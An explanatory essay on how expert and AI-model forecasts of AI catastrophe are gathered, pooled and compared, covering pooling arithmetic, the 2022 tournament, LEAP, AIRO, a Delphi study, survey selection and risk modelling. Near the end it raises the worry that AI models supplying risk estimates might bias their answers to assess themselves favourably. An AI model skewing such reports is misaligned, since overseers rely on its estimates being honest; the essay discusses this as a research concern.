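In this experiment, numbers were useful for locating the disagreement but did little to resolve it. The first pair of numbers didn't help much even with locating it. Asking the same people about several events and dates was more informative, because their answers showed that they agreed about powerful AI and disagreed about what would follow. The organisers did not run a comparison group that debated in words alone, so we can't tell how much of this the participants would have discovered without numbers. Most of the short-term questions will have answers by 2030, which may show which group forecasts AI better over a few years.

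The numbers may also exaggerate how much the groups disagree about what to do. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy, because both were "too damn high". Another called 1% a high risk. These sceptics might have signed the 2023 statement, but in a table of probabilities they would look like its opponents. They would still disagree with the concerned group about some policies, because a government that put the risk at 20% would accept much more expensive precautions than one that put it at 0.12%.

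A group that replaces its joint sentence with a table therefore loses a simple way to show that many people support the same action. Journalists could report the spread of estimates as proof that experts have no idea, or quote only the highest figure. The group would also lose people who are worried but don't want to give a number. Even Alexander, who defends made-up statistics, sees a use for joint statements. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reports that he and others defended statements of consensus when critics complained that a 2025 open letter on superintelligence gave no details of how a moratorium would work.

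Researchers can warn the public together and still state their individual views, so they don't have to agree on an estimate. In September 2026, Palisade Research, a safety non-profit, released videos in which current and former AI researchers gave warnings in their own words. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Nanda, who had earlier objected to off-the-cuff numbers, put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe of OpenAI said it was "anybody's guess" whether people would cure cancer, all lose their jobs or all die.

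A common statement can also let signatories add their own remarks, as one for employees of leading AI companies did in July 2026. According to the copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, 70 of the 1,134 signatories left a public comment and 267 signed anonymously. An optional box for a probability might get more answers than a comment box, since a number takes less effort to write, but many employees would probably want their figure published without their name. The organisers would have to specify the event and the date, or the answers would be as hard to compare as Amodei's and Hinton's.

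## What is gained by pooling numbers and ranking AI against other risks?

Anyone who collected a probability from each signatory of a warning would soon have to combine them, because journalists and officials want a single figure. They also want to know how it compares with the figures for nuclear war and pandemics. Several panels now publish both combined estimates and these comparisons, but their estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 range from less than 1% to more than 20%.

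### Combining 1%, 10% and 50%

Suppose three people put the chance of the same catastrophe by the same date at 1%, 10% and 50%. The mean of their estimates is 20.3% and the median is 10%. A third method is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which are 1 to 99, 1 to 9 and 1 to 1. Their product is 1 to 891, and the cube root of that is about 1 to 9.6, or a probability of 9.4%.

The methods react very differently when one person changes their answer.

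| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10%, 50% | 20.3% | 10% | 9.4% |
| 1%, 10%, 99% | 36.7% | 10% | 32.5% |
| One in a million, 10%, 50% | 20.0% | 10% | 0.5% |

The mean is right for someone who thinks that one of the three people has the correct probability but can't tell which, as with the two urns of marbles. The mean depends mostly on the highest estimates.

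The median is safest when some answers may be careless or exaggerated. Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament complained that some teammates gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, and that one said fewer than 100 future humans would ever live. A few answers like these barely move a median. But a median of 10% would also stay the same whether the most worried person said 11% or 99%, and a government might want to know about that difference.

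A more technical argument for the geometric mean of odds is that people who agree on how strong a piece of evidence is get the same result whether they pool before or after updating on it. Suppose all three people learn of a discovery that is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. They update to 2.9%, 25% and 75%, and the geometric mean of their new odds gives 23.8%. Updating the old pooled figure of 9.4% also gives 23.8%. With the arithmetic mean, they get 34.3% if they update before pooling and 43.4% if they pool first.

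Someone who prefers the mean can reply that the discovery should also change how much we trust each person. The person who said 50% was the least surprised by it. If we give more weight to people the more they expected the discovery, the average of the new estimates is exactly 43.4%.

The geometric mean of odds has a serious weakness for remote risks, because one tiny answer can greatly lower it. Many of the college graduates who answered "1 in X" may have meant only "almost no chance". In the last row of the table, one such answer cuts the pooled figure to a twentieth, and an answer of zero would make it zero.

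All three methods go wrong when people have different evidence. If two forecasters start at 10% and each makes a separate discovery that triples the odds, both will say 25%. Every method pools these estimates to 25%, but someone who knew of both discoveries would say 50%. Forecasters should therefore share their evidence before anyone pools their numbers.

The choice of pooling method often won't affect a decision. A government that would act on any risk above 2.5% would act on all three figures in the first row. In the last row, however, it would act on the mean or the median but not on the geometric mean of odds. If an organiser publishes the individual estimates, readers can check whether the method matters.

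### Errors that everyone shares

Averaging people's estimates cancels part of the error when some guess too high and others too low, so Shendruk's complaint that pooling baseless numbers yields "a single baseless number" is too strong in those cases. But averaging doesn't help with an error that everyone makes.

If the errors of *n* forecasters have a correlation of *ρ*, averaging their estimates multiplies the variance of the error by

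*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*.

Suppose one forecaster is typically wrong by 10 percentage points. If forecasters' errors are independent, the average of 100 forecasts is typically wrong by only 1 point. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically wrong by 7.1 points, and adding a million more forecasters would not bring that below 7.

Shared errors are likely for AI catastrophe because there is so little evidence and everyone reads the same few reports. The organisers of the 2022 tournament gave participants a list of seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were exactly 5%. One participant, whose own estimate of extinction by AI was 22%, suspected that others treated Ord's 10% as the highest respectable estimate and didn't want to exceed it. If so, the participants' answers were partly copies of Ord's and Carlsmith's, and a median of dozens of them contains much less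 information than it seems to.

### Ord's ranking

People who distrust every estimate of AI risk may still trust a comparison with other risks. If all the estimates in a list are ten times too high, their ranking is still correct. This is much of the appeal of the table in *The Precipice*, where Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe from each source within the next hundred years.

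| Source | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All existential risks | 1 in 6 |

Some positions in the ranking are much more certain than others. Because Ord's figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates, the ranges for AI and engineered pandemics overlap, and a reader who accepts both can't be sure that AI is more dangerous. The range for nuclear war, 0.03% to 0.3%, is well below either. Ord would have to have overestimated the existential risk from AI a hundredfold relative to nuclear war for AI to be no more of a risk.

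A ranking could misplace AI because the errors need not be the same for every risk. Astronomers can count asteroids, but the AI figure comes from judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for expecting exaggeration apply much more to AI than to asteroids.

The order also depends on what Ord counts, which is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A nuclear war could kill a billion people without causing that, so it can be near the bottom of this list even if it would be near the top of a list of things likely to kill a billion people. Even a correct ranking by probability doesn't settle where to spend money, since a smaller risk may be much cheaper to reduce.

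### AI beside nuclear war and pandemics

The 2022 tournament tested the ranking on more people. From June to October, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters estimated the main risks to humanity, first alone and then in teams. They defined a catastrophe as any event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The table shows the medians for the main causes. The expert figures for each risk come from specialists in that risk.

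| Cause, by 2100 | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

Both groups ranked AI as the greatest extinction risk, but the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe. So two people who disagree about whether AI or nuclear war is the greatest danger may both be reporting the superforecasters' views correctly, if one means extinction and the other means catastrophe.

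The groups also disagreed much more about AI than about nuclear weapons. The experts' probability of an AI catastrophe was nearly six times the superforecasters', while their probability of a nuclear catastrophe was twice as high. We would expect this if people have more evidence about nuclear war, but the choice of experts may have contributed. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and effective altruists had been discussing Ord's and Carlsmith's estimates for some time.

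The best evidence for the ranking argument comes from questions about dividing resources. The organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time, even though their extinction estimates differed eightfold. The organisers also asked them to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons ahead of AI only on this question, and only in the final survey. They may have thought that AI deserved less money overall but was underfunded in 2022. A donor choosing where to send the next $10,000 could therefore have followed either group and reached the same decision.

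The superforecasters' estimates also depended on when powerful AI would arrive. In a follow-up question, they put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at about 0.2%, but at 1% if people built artificial general intelligence or something equally transformative by 2070. They have since underestimated how fast AI would improve, which is a reason to give the 1% more weight than the tournament's headline figure implies.

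### LEAP and AIRO

The Forecasting Research Institute now repeats such questions through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers from 277 experts (63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. This mix is broader than in most earlier surveys, which asked only AI researchers or people who already worked on the risk.

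In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe, again defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The last row of the table comes from AIRO, the institute's dashboard of forecasts by AI models.

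| Chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, no scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts' estimates are about five times as high for 2050 and 2100 if AI progress is rapid, and more than twelve times as high for 2030. For anyone who thinks AI is already progressing rapidly, the third row represents the experts' opinion better than the second.

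The experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe from any cause. If AI progress is rapid, their median estimates for 2100 are 15% from any cause and 10% from AI. The institute calculated AI's share of the total risk for each expert, and the median share was about two-thirds in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one. The experts therefore agree with Ord that AI is the largest single danger, but only if AI keeps improving quickly.

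Even the two-thirds figure depends on how people classify a catastrophe with several causes. If terrorists used AI to design a virus that killed a billion people, it could count as an AI catastrophe or as a pandemic. Some panellists gave AI a large share because they could hardly imagine a future catastrophe in which it played no part, while others treated the familiar dangers as separate. The two groups might expect the same events and disagree only about what to call them.

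A median also leaves out how unsure the panel is. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from the uncertainty each expert expressed. A planner who consulted one typical expert would therefore miss about half of the panel's uncertainty, even if that expert fully reported her own.

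AIRO, the Automated AI Risk Outlook, began in September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a weekly process in which several leading AI models search the web and submit probabilities with short reasons, and the institute takes the unweighted median. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) names the first four models as GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Their estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The median of four estimates is halfway between the middle two, so with this range a median of 6% would imply a mean of 5.25%.

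AIRO can include far more questions than people would have the patience to answer. For example, each model forecast how capable the best AI would be in six months, then estimated how the risk would change if AI did better than expected. When each model assumed a result at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the estimated probability of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by 42%.

AIRO's closeness to LEAP for 2030 is weak confirmation, because two of its models come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, they learned from much of the same text, and they can look up LEAP's results before answering. The AI systems that match superforecasters do so on questions that are resolved within months, so their record is little evidence of how accurate forecasts for 2050 are. For that year, AIRO's figure is three times the experts'.

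In its announcement of AIRO, the institute wrote that Amodei had estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades, and contrasted this with LEAP's 0.3% and 2%. Amodei had not specified extinction or a deadline. If an institute that specialises in precise questions can make this mistake, other people will make it too when they compare pooled figures.

### One in five by 2030

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives much more alarming numbers. They come from a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 AI risks for the next five years.

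Without additional measures against the risks, the average chance of a catastrophe was 21.5% for "dangerous capabilities" (such as deception and weapons design), 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18.0% for the concentration of power. With practical, cost-effective measures, these figures fell to 12%, 12% and 11%.

The highest of these figures is about 70 times LEAP's 0.3%, but the two studies differ in almost every way that could matter.

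| | LEAP, 2026 | Delphi study, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a catastrophe | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to society |
| Assumption about safeguards | None | No additional measures |
| Pooled figure | Median | Mean |
| Who answered | The expert panel | Experts who said they knew about that risk |
| Highest estimate by 2030 | 0.3% | 21.5% |

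The difference in definitions probably explains most of the gap. Ten per cent of humanity is about 800 million people, which is 800 times the Delphi study's threshold for deaths, and the study also counts purely financial losses. Pilot tests started with a threshold of $10 billion, which the researchers raised because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year.

LEAP's answers confirm how much a threshold can matter. The panel also estimated the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance by 2050 and a one-in-four chance by 2031. The second figure may assume that the event happens by 2050, in which case the overall chance by 2031 is about 16% rather than 25%. Lowering the threshold therefore raised the same panel's estimate from 0.3% to roughly that of the Delphi experts.

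But LEAP should have produced a higher figure than the Delphi study, since 50 deaths are far more likely than a million and the 21.5% covers only one of 24 risks. The Delphi study also counted harms such as the global collapse of democracy, which may explain part of the discrepancy. The rest must come from differences in the participants and the method.

The experts in the Delphi study were probably more worried than most. Some of them volunteered through a public form, and each rated only the risks they specialised in. Saeri and colleagues accept that both could raise the estimates. Of the 826 people they invited directly or through colleagues, 163 took part.

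The format could have raised the figures too. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who had no idea and spread the points evenly would give catastrophe 20%, but would give a different figure if the scale had a different number of levels. Averaging the answers instead of taking the median then gives more weight to the highest estimates.

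Eighteen of the 24 risks had at least a 10% estimated chance of catastrophe. If they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 85%. If they all depended on the same event, the combined chance could be as low as the largest single estimate. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined chance and warn readers not to infer that it is high. Many of the risks overlap. For instance, a bioweapon designed with AI could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

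The study is more useful for comparing safeguards and responsibilities than for predicting a disaster, but its ranking of the risks is fragile. The five most severe risks scored between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale. Overreliance on AI ranked twentieth by severity but eighth when the researchers asked everyone to name their top three concerns.

### Who answers a survey

A large sample doesn't solve the problem of selection. 2,778 AI researchers answered a 2023 survey about the future of their field. The organisers asked roughly half of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. A minority of very worried researchers pulled the mean to more than three times the median, so one newspaper could accurately report the result as "5%" and another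 as "one in six".

The organisers had invited about 20,000 people, and only about 14% took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. If the other 86% agreed with him and would have given an average of 2%, the average for everyone invited would have been about 4% instead of 16%. But researchers might have ignored the survey because they were busy, in which case the result would hardly change. We can't tell which explanation is right without a follow-up of the people who didn't answer.

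Selection is much easier to see in a March 2026 survey, reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). Kestin and Soares questioned the audience at a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares's book with Yudkowsky. They used the wording of the 2023 question but told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median answer beforehand was already in the 40–60% band, and the mean was 50.5%.

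Most of the audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction. Before it began, 93% of them agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024 and 70% of American voters in 2023. Selection very likely explains much of the difference, though some of it may reflect how much AI improved between the surveys.

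The answer choices probably raised the estimates too. The audience chose from seven bands, and the lowest was "under 5%". Someone who thought the chance was one in a million had to choose that band, which the researchers counted as 2.5%. The median researcher's 2023 estimate of 5% would have fallen on the border between the lowest two bands, which could make it look like an extreme answer.

After the talk, the median estimate rose to the 60–80% band. Of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. An hour of conversation can considerably change a pooled estimate if the group is new to the topic. Whether or not the newcomers became better informed, their second answers were not independent, because they had all just heard the same speaker.

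Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Like the signatures on a joint warning, this result doesn't show how likely each person thinks a catastrophe is.

If LEAP's experts were unusually calm or unusually worried to begin with, their median will be too low or too high every time. But because LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, a change in the median from one year to the next will still show that their views have changed.

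### Building an estimate from parts

Researchers can ask people about the steps that lead to a disaster and calculate the overall risk from their answers, instead of pooling their final estimates. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe this method and apply it to cyberattacks in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They choose a type of attack, break it into measurable parts, estimate the damage without AI, and then ask experts how much each part would change if an AI model reached a certain score on a relevant test.

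Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt ten attacks a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success does $2 million of damage. The total damage is 100 × 10 × 0.05 × $2 million = $100 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 150 and the success rate to 8%, the total becomes $240 million, so AI adds $140 million a year.

The experts don't know these figures exactly, so each expert gives a most likely value and a range for every figure. In a technique called Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks a random value from each range, calculates the damage and repeats this thousands of times. If the damage exceeds $1 billion in 3% of the runs, the estimated chance of a loss that large is 3%.

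This answers some of the objections to p(doom). As with Carlsmith's premises, critics can see which part they disagree with, but here researchers can also test some of the parts, for example by measuring how much an AI model helps novice hackers. Murray and colleagues also point out that if a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and none appears, people will know to review it. Regulators can also set limits on such figures. American aviation rules, for example, require that failures that would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

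Biologists have given similar conditional estimates. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, such as solving laboratory problems as well as a top team of virologists. Over ten years, those are chances of about 3% and 14%. A government can use the difference to decide how much to spend on keeping such abilities away from terrorists.

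Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, list the difficulties that 22 experts raised at a workshop on these models. One is that most models treat their parts as independent, though they rarely are. Suppose an attack has four steps and there is a 50% chance that AI can carry out each one. If the steps are independent, the chance that AI can carry out the whole attack is about 6%. If one underlying ability decides all four, the chance is 50%. Modellers could estimate the connection between every pair of parts, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from ten with five parts to 45 with ten. Carlsmith avoids this problem by estimating each premise's probability assuming the earlier premises are true.

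Models also cover only the scenarios someone has thought of. Workshop participants saw many current models as giving a minimum for the total risk, which doesn't tell a regulator whether the risk is below a limit. Models probably miss the most in loss of control, where there are no past cases to suggest scenarios. Adding detail doesn't necessarily help, since every new part needs another guess and the result can look more accurate than it is.

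No one can check the final figure against catastrophes that haven't happened, but researchers can test individual parts or see whether the answer changes a lot when they alter an uncertain guess. Because few people are expert in both AI and, say, virology, some modellers now ask AI models for the missing estimates. Jackson and colleagues call this circular, since the systems would be helping to assess themselves. A system that understood what its answers were for might also have a reason to bias them. The same worry applies to AIRO.

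The workshop favoured building several models with different assumptions and comparing them, as climate scientists do. If the results agree, we can be somewhat more confident in them, provided the models don't all rely on the same experts. If the results differ, researchers can find out which assumption is responsible. Two models may also give different estimates of the damage but rank safeguards in the same order. That ranking is enough for an official who has already decided to spend money on AI and only needs to choose between those safeguards, but an official who would have to take the money from pandemic preparedness also needs to know the size of the risk.
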